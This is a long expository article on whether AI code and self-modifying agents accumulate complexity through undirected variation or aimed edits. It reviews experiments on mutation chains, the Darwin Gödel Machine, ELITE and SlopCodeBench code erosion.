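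Finally, an AI system can rewrite a program from scratch. A cell lineage has to survive every intermediate step, whereas an agent can build a replacement while the old version keeps running, then switch over. This could remove thousands of dependencies at once, including ones that nobody had identified. But the agent needs a description of what the program must do. If the only complete description is the old code, the agent may reproduce many of the old dependencies, because it cannot tell which behaviour other systems rely on and which is left over from earlier edits.

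## What language models produce when nothing selects among their outputs

Without selection, any growth in an AI loop has to come from the language model's own tendencies. Researchers have run such loops with programs, sentences, stories and pictures, and most settled into a few familiar forms instead of becoming steadily more complicated. This is evidence against the persistent variation bias that CNE would need. However, most of the experiments measured variety rather than size, and ordinary code did grow under some instructions.

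### Three hundred mutations in a row

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Can Gurkan, Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row. Each program steers an agent around a grid. The agent can check whether a neighbouring square is empty or contains a wall, hazard or resource, and it can move, turn or do nothing. At each step, the model received the current program, a list of allowed commands and a one-line instruction to change the program. The software asked the model to correct any invalid program and accepted every valid one, whether or not it was useful.

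The researchers counted the distinct programs in each chain and the distinct skeletons, their term for a program's structural form. Two programs have the same skeleton if they differ only in details such as directions and actions. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward, otherwise turn right".

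The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. For comparison, the researchers ran 150 chains with a classical genetic programming method, which replaces a random branch of the program with a random new one. The classical chains visited about 143 forms each. The paper reports a median of about 10 for the language model, although its counts for the individual chains give a median of 7. In 87% of its chains, the model produced fewer than 20 forms, so more than 93% of the changes in those chains led back to a form it had already used.

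In most chains, new programs and forms became rare after the first 50 to 100 steps. Many chains then alternated between two programs. Others stayed close to one program for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different one and got stuck again.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. This table gives the number of different programs in a chain, followed by the number of forms:

| Wording | Small starting program | Medium | Large |
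|---|---|---|---|
| "exploratory modifications" | 249 / 142 | 162 / 86 | 278 / 168 |
| "structural changes" | 124 / 47 | 135 / 55 | 133 / 48 |
| "a change to the existing structure" | 28 / 7 | 26 / 4 | 227 / 7 |
| "minor but meaningful modifications" | 41 / 10 | 50 / 7 | 119 / 4 |
| "slightly altered version" | 4 / 2 | 41 / 3 | 221 / 5 |

Gurkan and colleagues consider the effect of wording hard to predict, and the two instructions about structure support this view. They sound alike, but one led to about 50 forms and the other to at most seven. Asking for creativity or exploration produced many forms more reliably. All four of the 50 instructions that did so led to more than 20 forms from every starting program, and only one other instruction had the same result.

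The last row shows why the researchers counted forms as well as programs. Starting from the large program, the model wrote 221 different programs, but they had only five forms. A larger program has more directions and actions to swap, so it can change for a long time without changing its structure.

To see how much chance mattered, the researchers repeated four of the instructions 30 times each, starting from the medium program. The "exploratory" instruction averaged 140 forms, almost the same as classical mutation, while an instruction to apply "a small mutation" averaged 1.7. Single chains could be misleading, since the "exploratory" chain from the same starting program had reached only 86 forms in the first test.

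The comparison between models is less certain because it used one chain for each combination of model and instruction. The differences among the seven models were still very large. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same form. GPT-5 Mini, with reasoning switched on so that it worked through the problem before answering, produced up to 225 forms, and in at least one chain it never repeated a program. The models ranked in roughly the same order under all four instructions. Reasoning also increased variety in the Gemini model, though the experiment doesn't show why. Some of the variety may come from corrections, since models that wrote more invalid programs had to try again more often.

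### Variety and size

Gurkan and colleagues did not report how large the programs became, but their counts limit how much most of them can have grown. Programs with the same form have the same number of parts, so a program can reach a new record size only by taking a new form. In a chain with seven forms, this can happen at most six times. If a chain alternates between two programs, each step removes what the previous step added, so additions and removals balance, as they do when growth stops in the two-rate model.

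This reasoning doesn't apply to the chains that kept producing new forms. In a chain with 140 forms, the programs might have grown steadily or stayed about the same size. The classical baseline can't be used to compare how fast the two methods make programs grow, because the researchers limited its programs to a depth of four to keep them about as large as the language models' programs. The limit doesn't explain why the language models found so few forms, since the classical method would probably have found even more without it.

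The programming language was also tiny. It has no functions or variables, so one part of a program cannot call another or use a value that another part stored. Calls and shared values are two of the main ways parts of ordinary software depend on each other. The researchers studied only the text of the programs and did not run them, so they could not detect whether one part hid damage in another.

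In a large code base, an agent can add a file, a tool or a setting without changing any existing code. A model that keeps returning to the same few forms in a 20-line program might still add a new file to a large code base in every round. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models don't automatically make small programs more complex, but much weaker evidence about large projects.

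### Rewriting ordinary code

Experiments with ordinary programming languages did measure size. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 Java files more readable, then repeated the request on each result, for five rounds in total. They kept every version. The files came from a teaching collection and were already well written, but the average file grew from about 56 lines of code to 73, and from about three methods (Java's name for functions) to six.

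Most of the changes happened early. The first round left 45% of lines unchanged, the second 76% and the fifth 92%. Versions of the files that started with meaningless names or without comments also ended up with about 73 lines of code and six methods, so the result depended little on how readable the files were at the start.

The code became more complex, as measured by its parts and dependencies, because the old methods now had to call the new ones. No test selected for the extra methods, so this is a variation bias towards addition. But the bias weakened within a few rounds, and five rounds are too few to show whether a slow increase would continue. Each split may also have made the code easier to read, which was the purpose of the instruction.

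Growth depended on the instruction here too. When Peitek and colleagues asked the model to improve readability "especially with respect to identifier naming", the number of lines and methods stayed about the same. But the model kept changing names, much as the bakers kept switching between "mix" and "stir". Even in the later rounds, it renamed something in about 20% of lines.

Vaguer instructions seem to cause more growth. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran 12-turn conversations with four models. From the second turn on, the model received only its own previous answer and a request such as "Improve it". In programming tasks, the code grew while its meaning changed little. The share of correct programs was usually highest at the start and often fell to near zero by the fourth turn.

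The models saw the original task only in the first turn, so they could not check their later changes against it. A loop with tests would have rejected most of the broken versions. The experiment therefore shows that models tend to add code when asked for an unspecified improvement, but not how much of that growth would remain if the code had to keep working.

The same researchers found growth without new content when they asked for research ideas. When told to make the idea more novel, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a final answer more than 16 times as long as its first, but fewer than 9% of the two- and three-word phrases in that final answer were new to the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4's answers grew about fourfold under the same instruction, and 84% of the phrases in its last answer were new. The Llama model's answers became longer but less varied, so a low count of forms can't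 be used to measure size.

Open-ended revision can also make code less secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o made 40 rounds of open-ended changes intended to improve ten secure programs in C and Java. After five rounds, critical security flaws had increased by 37.6%, and more complex code tended to contain more flaws. According to the review, studies of this kind are limited by the small number of models and starting programs they have used.

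### Pictures and paraphrases

Chains also settle when the output is not code. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected a model that draws pictures from captions to one that describes pictures. They started from 100 very different captions and ran each for 100 rounds at each of seven levels of randomness. In one chain, a prime minister with strategy documents turned into people reading in a library, and then into a luxurious red room.

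Hintze and colleagues sorted the final captions of all 700 chains into clusters and found 12 common motifs, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. That number is approximate, because the sorting method puts every caption into some cluster, and they found about 15 to 20 when they analysed each level of randomness separately. The visible resemblance among pictures that started from unrelated captions is better evidence of convergence. In tests with other models, the choice of captioning model affected how far the captions moved at each step, but the choice of drawing model made almost no difference.

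The captions were limited to 50 words. Any detail missing from a caption disappeared from the next picture, so the loop could not have accumulated detail even if both models tended to add it. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, pictures that had settled on one generic motif sometimes switched to another after several hundred rounds, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*.

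Language models that repeatedly paraphrase a text often end up alternating between two versions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. For example, paraphrases of a sentence about the US Senate filibuster alternated between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection". When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased paragraphs, versions two rounds apart differed by about 20% in edit distance, while a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 68%.

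The alternation makes sense because the model has to write something that differs from the current text but means the same thing, and the version before the current one does both. When the researchers also showed the model that earlier version and asked it to avoid both, it rotated among three versions. The cycle persisted when they switched between models or between wordings of the instruction.

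These chains did involve some selection, however. In each round, the program generated ten paraphrases and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. When Wang and colleagues kept one at random instead, the cycle weakened, so part of the regularity came from the selection rule.

An instruction can also prevent a chain from settling. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-step chains from the same sentence about the power of music. The instruction for the first chain was to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning. The sentence changed little at each step and stayed in a small region of similar meanings. Tacheny calls this a contractive loop. The instruction for the second chain was to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea. That chain quickly lost nearly all resemblance to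 the original and never settled.

This test used one small model and one starting sentence, and the second instruction explicitly required a change of meaning. Still, every output in the wandering chain was a single sentence, so a chain can keep producing new content without its outputs getting larger.

### Training on the output

The models in all of these experiments stayed the same, but variety can also disappear when each new model trains on text that the previous one wrote, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes a rare disease, and the next model trains on 1,000 documents drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease. If that happens, and models can only reproduce what they have seen, no later model will mention it either. This random loss is a form of drift, and it removes rare content first.

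Javaji and colleagues summarize the research on repeatedly training models on model output. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this causes collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that adding the new text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, can prevent it. In the example, the document about the disease would then always remain available. Later theoretical work by Barzilai and Shamir found that collapse can still occur under some conditions even when the original data is kept.

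### A preferred length

If models tend to return to familiar forms, they may also have a preferred size. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested this with chains of 50 steps in which each model received a text from the previous one and rephrased it, continued it or took inspiration from it. For each combination of model and task, they fitted a straight line:

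final length = *I* + *s* × starting length

If *s* is between 0 and 1, only a text of length *I*/(1 − *s*) stays the same length from start to finish. With *I* = 600 characters and *s* = 0.25, this length is 800 characters. A text of 400 characters would grow to 700, and one of 2,000 would shrink to 1,100. The strength of the pull toward this length is 1 − *s*, here 0.75.

For every combination, Perez and colleagues found such a point for the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. The pull on length was weaker than the pull on toxicity, and its direction varied by model. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them. A language model therefore doesn't always add more than it removes, and the same model may lengthen a short text and shorten a long one.

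Looser tasks had a stronger pull, which was strongest for continuing a text and weakest for rephrasing. The strength of the pull measures how little the result depends on the starting text, not how many different texts the chain produces. A chain of story continuations can keep nothing of the original and still produce something new at every step, so this result does not contradict the finding that programs varied more under instructions to explore.

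Without selection, most of these models moved towards familiar forms, adding or removing material depending on how the current version compared with those forms. Requests for unspecified improvements tended to make code longer, while a request for better names did not change its size. Fewer chains settled when the prompt asked for exploration or the model used reasoning. The leading agents of late 2026 are stronger than the models in these experiments, so they may settle less, but more variety would not necessarily mean more growth.

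For CNE, this kind of bias would make code grow only until it reached the size the model prefers. A large project might keep growing, because a preferred length for each file doesn't limit the number of files. Peitek's chains show a small version of this, since the model doubled the number of methods while the code grew by only about 30%. To test this across a whole project, researchers would need to run an agent on a large code base without selection and count the files, the calls between them, and the lines in each file.

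## Whether self-modifying agents improve by aim or by selection

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück studied how bacteria become resistant to a virus and showed that mutations arise whether or not an organism needs them. A self-modifying agent can work differently, because a language model can read the record of a failure before it proposes an edit. The edit is aimed if the failure the model reads influences which failures the edit repairs. An agent can also improve without aim if it makes varied edits and a test selects the better versions.

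Whether an agent aims its edits matters for constructive neutral evolution (CNE) because CNE requires a part to be present before the damage it hides. An aimed edit responds to an existing fault, so any dependency it creates is an ordinary repair. If an agent instead adds parts regardless of its current faults, some of those parts may later hide damage.

### An archive of coding agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on programming tasks instead.

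The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each iteration, the program draws a parent from an archive of agents and usually picks a task that the parent failed. It gives OpenAI's reasoning model o1 the log of that attempt, the parent's patch and the hidden test results, and prompts it to propose one improvement to the agent that isn't specific to that task. The parent then implements the proposal in its own code, producing a child. If the child compiles and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

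The choice of parent is more selective. Each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. With no children, an agent that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of an agent that solves 20%. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of the weaker agent. The program therefore favours high scores but keeps returning to agents it has rarely tried.

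After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The agent had gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and it now made several attempts at a task and asked another model to choose among them. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues also tried three simpler designs:

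| Design | Best score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% |
| Always edit the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% |
| The initial agent edits every descendant | 39.0% |
| No archive, always edit the newest working agent | 23.0% |

### Which failures the edits repaired

Zhang and colleagues published the DGM's logs, and in October 2026 Rong He used them to test for aim. The test relies on the program choosing at random which failed task o1 reads. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves five of them. If reading a particular failure made no difference, the chance that the child solves the task o1 read is 5/40. Adding up these chances over all edits gives the number of times a child should solve the task o1 read if the edits had no aim.

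Across six runs on two benchmarks, He found 145 edits that produced a working child and whose target the program retested. The children solved 12 of the 145 targets, against 16.4 expected by chance. In the run that reached 50%, they solved none of 23, against 2.8 expected. Overall, children solved 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. This 3.3-point difference is within the range of chance, so it is not evidence that showing a failure made its repair less likely.

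Ordinary significance tests assume that cases are independent, but in the DGM each edit affects which parents and failures come later. The analysis therefore used a test that starts with an imaginary stake of one unit and bets, edit by edit, that the child will solve the target. Without aim, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. After 145 edits, it was 0.15 units. A conventional version of the test would have had a 96% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage for the target and a 72% chance of detecting a six-point one. The logs therefore make strong aim unlikely but can't rule out a small effect.

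The edits weren't aimed at broader groups of tasks either. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, children repaired more failures in the target's language than in other languages, but the difference was about what chance would produce. On SWE-bench, children were no more likely to repair failures in the target's software project than failures in other projects.

On SWE-bench, the DGM sometimes replaces the failed task with a general goal, such as avoiding empty patches (attempts that end without changing the code). Every working child that had this goal and took at least 50 tests left fewer patches empty than its parent. But edits with a named goal raised the overall score by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.33 for edits that started from a failure. After also counting attempts that didn't produce a working child with at least 50 tests, He found only weak evidence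 that naming a goal helped.

### A general improvement does not register as aimed

The test can miss improvements that were aimed at a particular failure, as He acknowledges. Suppose a parent agent fails because it damages a file while overwriting it, and o1 responds by proposing a tool that changes single lines. If the tool helps equally with all of the parent's failures, the targeted failure is no more likely to be fixed than the others, even though it prompted the edit. The DGM prompts o1 for this kind of general improvement.

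He replies that failures usually have different causes, so removing the cause of one failure should help with it more than with the average failure. This is reasonable, but it depends on how varied the causes are. Early in the main run, o1 responded to three different failures in two software projects by proposing an editor that can change a range of lines. Either o1 found a cause that all three shared, or it would have proposed the new editor whatever it read.

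Research on prompts supports improvement by selection. Some methods treat written feedback on errors as a kind of gradient, the quantity a training algorithm uses to determine which way to adjust a model's weights. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that these methods often improve performance but that the analogy doesn't explain how. According to He, the researchers got about the same results with deliberately wrong labels, and attributed the gains to generic instructions and to selection among the resulting prompts.

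### Rising scores from edits that average zero

In the logs of the main SWE-bench run, edits raised the score by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. A typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

Some of that spread is evaluation noise. In the run without an archive, the standard deviation was only 3.3 points. If none of those edits had any effect, all 3.3 points are noise in the difference between two tests, or about 2.3 points per test (3.3/√2). He treats this estimate as an upper limit. The 3.3 points are well below the roughly 7 that the standard-error formula gives for the difference between two independent sets of 60 tasks at a 20% success rate, mainly because parent and child attempt the same tasks. If the main run was equally noisy, the edits' real effects had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points (√(7.2² − 3.3²)).

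In the run without an archive, every working child replaced its parent regardless of its score. The agent started at 20.0%, and no version scored above 23.3% in 80 iterations. About 26 of the attempts produced a working agent, so an average gain of half a point per edit would have added about 13 points in total. Simulations suggest that an average gain of more than about half a point doesn't fit this run.

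Edits whose effects average zero can still raise scores steeply if a program builds on the good ones. If each edit is equally likely to add or subtract six points, a lineage needs only five lucky edits to go from 20% to 50%, and an archive gives it many chances at each one. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) was simulated 2,000 times with edits whose true effects averaged zero. The simulations used the DGM's own rules for choosing parents, and took the noise and the share of child agents that worked from the logs. The median best score was 0.51, against 0.50 in the real run, and 90% of the simulated runs ended between 0.37 and 0.65. When the initial agent made all the edits, the median was 0.44, against a real score of 0.39.

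The simulation took its spread of effects from the same logs, so it shows only that selection could have produced the rise. For the run without an archive, He assumed that edits had no effect, so the simulated and real scores match almost automatically. It is also unclear why the same models' edits would have large effects in one run and no effect in another.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the DGM's lead over the fixed editor to agents that get better at improving themselves. Work by the researcher He supports a narrower advantage. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working child, compared with 33% when the initial agent did the editing. But agents with higher scores didn't make more valuable edits. Self-editing gave selection more candidates, which He compares to the evolution of organisms that tolerate more mutations.

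### Small models that aimed their repairs

He also ran experiments in which language models did aim their changes. In the first, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of written instructions. It then read one question it had got wrong, along with its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. Of 27 rewrites, 14 led the model to answer that question correctly, compared with 7.6 expected without aim.

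These rewrites nevertheless lowered the score by 19.0 points on average. They repaired about 10 of the 37 failures and broke about 44 of the 143 correct answers. Much of the loss involved one line instructing the model to reason briefly and finish in a fixed format. Rewrites that kept this line lost 4.9 points, while those that changed it lost 26.0, often because the model ran out of space or gave its answer in a form the scoring program didn't accept. More lenient scoring roughly halved the average loss. Only four of the 27 rewrites beat the original, so a loop that kept only higher-scoring rewrites would have rejected the other 23.

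Aimed edits did better when the instructions contained mistakes. Adding three wrong rules reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 53.3%. One rule required rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and another required writing counts in words. The third, about navigation questions, did no harm because the model didn't follow it. Rewrites then gained an average of 5.4 points, because correcting one rule could repair many failures.

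The model treated the three rules differently. After seeing a failure that the rounding rule had caused, it restricted the rule and repaired the question in five of six cases. It never fixed the rule about counts in 12 attempts. In six of them, it wrongly decided that it had broken the rule, and two rewrites made the rule stricter. Only one of the 28 rewrites removed the harmless navigation rule. When the model rewrote the instructions without seeing a failure, it removed that rule all four times, but those rewrites lost 12.4 points on average. An editor that focuses on one failure has little reason to change a useless line elsewhere, so better aim may leave more useless material in place.

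A second study kept the target failure fixed and varied which failure the editor was shown. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 points more often after being shown the target itself than after being shown another failure from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. This time the editor couldn't change the rules on answer length and format, and Qwen's edits to clean instructions lowered scores by at most a point on average on questions that neither the editor nor the selection step had used.

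In another case from this study, feedback mattered but the target had no advantage over a similar failure. An agent answered questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs with a library of helper functions. Failures of the same kind often shared a cause, such as a function that read only the first page of orders. A different failure of the same kind helped the editor as much as the target did, while a failure of another kind led to far fewer repairs. Comparing the target only with similar failures would have shown no aim.

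He then let Qwen3-4B revise its instructions for eight rounds, using two kinds of edit, and compared them with GEPA, an existing method for improving prompts. When the instructions contained the rounding rule, all three procedures gained 13.3 to 14.5 points on new questions by removing it. On clean instructions, none changed the average score by more than 0.6 points. This suggests that having a fault the editor can repair matters more than which editing procedure is used, although the clean and faulty instructions also differed in how much room they left for improvement.

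### Improvement without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) describes an agent that improved without ever seeing a test score, which shouldn't happen if the effects of its edits average zero. The system, ELITE, starts from the same kind of simple agent as the DGM. In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, and the agent implements each one separately, starting from the same parent. The model then inspects the seven versions, judges which changes work together and which are redundant, conflicting, incomplete or too complex, and rewrites the ones it wants as a single new version.

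In one round, one version reported whether a shell command had failed but stalled on long output. Another read long output but didn't report failures. A version that combined the two did both. In the run that ELITE's developers examined most closely, the model used the main idea from 25 of 41 eligible proposals.

Two automatic checks replace task scores. They test whether the code compiles, its tools load and the new agent can complete a basic exchange of messages. If the combined version fails, the parent stays. The checks act as purifying selection on basic function, but they can't distinguish an excellent agent from a mediocre one.

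The main experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from 2026, and 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. The developers tested the finished agents on two other benchmarks as well, with 50 tasks each. This table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Version | Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 3 |
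| ELITE without the checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 3 |
| One proposal per round, nothing to combine | 81.7 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 1 |
| Model picks one of seven versions | 83.3 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 1 |
| Score on 30 Pro tasks picks one of seven | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 1 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 3 |

Without the checks, ELITE ended slightly below its starting point on Pro, about 13 points below it on Verified and about 19 points below it on Polyglot, probably because it keeps only one current version, so a broken agent becomes the parent of all later ones. Task scores were still useful, since picking the highest-scoring version in each round gave the best result on Pro, though ELITE did better on the two benchmarks not used for that selection.

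The variant with one proposal per round provides the cleanest evidence, because neither a test nor a model chose among alternatives. It gained 21.7 points on Pro but nothing on the other two benchmarks. Overfitting to scores can't explain this, since the system never saw any. The edits may have fixed faults that matter mainly in Pro's harder tasks. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven points, so a modest gain elsewhere could also have gone undetected. A second run might give different results.

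ELITE also raised other models' scores. Qwen-3.7-Plus rose from 33.3% to 45.6% on Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 with mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, rose from 71.7% to 83.3% in one run.

### Why the two results differ

Price's theorem splits growth in performance, like growth in program size, into an effect of selection and an average difference between parents and offspring. In the DGM, selection could have produced all of the improvement, since simulations by He reached similar scores with edits that had no effect on average. In ELITE's one-proposal variant, scores did not affect what survived, so the improvement had to come from the edits.

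That ELITE variant is closely comparable to the DGM without an archive because both built on every child that passed basic checks. The best score from the DGM without an archive was 3.3 points above its start, while the ELITE variant finished 21.7 points above its own. Individual edits also gained more on average in the first successful round of one ELITE run than in the DGM's main run, where the average gain was 1.1 points. In that ELITE round, six of the seven versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh, which was broken, scored 3.3%. The average of all seven was therefore between 66% and 72%, at least six points above the initial agent.

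Better models are one possible explanation. The DGM used o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and a 2026 model may make edits that help on average. Another is ELITE's design, in which the model reads the whole agent and looks for weaknesses in its code, whereas o1 worked mainly from one failed attempt. ELITE's edits aren't aimed in the sense of He's test, because the model doesn't see a failure, but they aren't blind either.

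The starting agent also matters. In the ELITE run above, 21.7 of the 26.7 points gained came from the first accepted version, probably because the initial agent had obvious faults. The established agent gained only 1.6 points from its first accepted version and averaged about two points per version over six versions. The DGM may have followed the same pattern, since its average gain per edit shrank as the run went on. Comparing ELITE's first round with the DGM's whole run therefore exaggerates the difference between the two systems.

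Newer models don't guarantee improvement either. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini revise a minimal harness over five rounds without test results. The average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 5.6 points. When the models did see test results, the revised harnesses still gave no average gain on held-out tasks.

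Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks these models can solve. Revising the harness helped much more in unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise the harness as it played and 43.3 when the harness stayed fixed. As in the experiments with planted rules, revision helped more where the existing setup limited the model.

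Giving the editor better evidence may also improve its edits. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the editor compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or different agents' attempts at the same task. After 200 task evaluations and 24 edits, the best agent solved 93.2% of 60 Polyglot tasks. An earlier system that showed its editor one failure at a time reached 77.9% with the same budget. Removing one kind of comparison lowered the result to 79.7%, and removing the other lowered it to 74.6%. These results suggest that what the editor reads can affect the quality of its edits. However, Liu and colleagues also changed which tasks the agents attempted, and they didn't measure whether the edits fixed the failures shown.

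The DGM logs are good evidence that selection can drive improvement when edits are unaimed and their average effect is close to zero, but the logs come from older models, so this shouldn't be treated as a general rule. ELITE makes it plausible that edits by newer models help on average when the agent they are working on has obvious faults. Even then, useless code can still get in, because the same edit can contain both useful and useless additions.

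### Separating the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by making many separate edits to the same parent, without building on any of them. They would repeat this with different models and starting agents, and vary what the editor reads. It could read a randomly chosen failure, a failure from an unrelated agent or only the source code. Every child would attempt the same new tasks, and broken children would score zero.

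The average change in score would show whether edits help without selection. If edits help because models have improved, newer models should have a higher average whatever they read. If edits help because of ELITE's design, reading the source code should help older models too. If edits help mainly because the starting agent is poor, the average should fall towards zero when the same models edit a mature agent.

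Measuring whether the average edit improves an agent would take many edits. If the edits' true effects have a standard deviation of 6.4 points and measurement noise has one of 2.3, single results have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. The average of 100 edits would then have a standard error of about 0.7 points, too large to detect a half-point gain reliably. With 400 edits, the standard error would fall to about 0.34 points, enough to distinguish a one-point average gain from zero if the researchers also measured the parent agent's score precisely.

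Researchers could measure aim by planting several unrelated faults in the parent and showing the editor a failure caused by one of them. Aimed edits would repair that fault more often than the others, while a general improvement would help equally whichever fault the editor saw. Comparing faults instead of single tasks would also detect aim when many failures share a cause.

Measuring the contribution of selection requires running a full loop. Starting from the same parent, one version of the loop would keep a random working child in each round, another would keep the child that a model prefers, and a third would keep the child with the highest score. The researchers could also plant a few useless functions in the parent and count how many remain after 50 rounds. If just as many survive under all three rules, then neither the model's judgement nor selection on scores removes useless code.

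## How code grows when agents keep extending it

In most of the experiments so far, the agent's task stayed the same throughout. In ordinary software work, people keep asking for new features, which agents must add code to provide, so a longer program is weak evidence of undirected accumulation. Better evidence would be code growth that the new features don't require, or old functions that start to need extra code they once worked without.

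*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 successive stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that at the first checkpoint only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of earlier conversations. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses how to organize the code and has to build on that choice later.

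No agent solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline in the code. Erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of decisions it makes plus one. Each function has a mass:

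mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is then the share of the program's mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions. The first has a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so its mass is 4 × √16 = 16. The second has a complexity of 6 and 25 lines, for a mass of 30, and the third has a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, for a mass of 72. Only the third has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 72/118, or 61%. A new feature then requires eight more decisions. If the agent puts them in the third function, which grows to a complexity of 20 and 64 lines, erosion rises to 160/206, or 78%. If it writes a new function with a complexity of 9 and 25 lines instead, erosion falls to 72/163, or 44%.

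Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are duplicated or flagged as wasteful. The flags come from 137 rules for patterns such as a variable used only once. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 40 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 80/200, or 40%.

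Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The function first used a standard library to read the options a user types, but by the end the agent had replaced the library with a handwritten loop with a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

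Since both measures are shares, a program can double in length without changing either. But growth can still raise erosion, because none of a function's mass counts until its complexity goes from 10 to 11, and then all of it does. As small programs gain features, more functions will cross that threshold, so new requirements may explain part of the rise.

Higher erosion also had almost no relation to whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (a correlation of −0.02). The number of lines predicted failure somewhat better (−0.21) and the cost of the next checkpoint much better (0.50). Those correlations may arise partly because later checkpoints have both longer programs and harder requirements. So there is good evidence that agents' code gets less tidy, but only weak evidence that this soon breaks it.

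Average erosion also varied by model, rising slightly from 0.70 in Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 in Opus 4.7 but falling from 0.73 in GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 in GPT 5.5. The leading agents of late 2026 are newer than all of these, and because erosion moved in opposite directions for the two companies' models, extrapolating from either trend would be risky.

### Human projects and Lehman's laws

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues took 473 Python projects from GitHub and measured up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each one's history:

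| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
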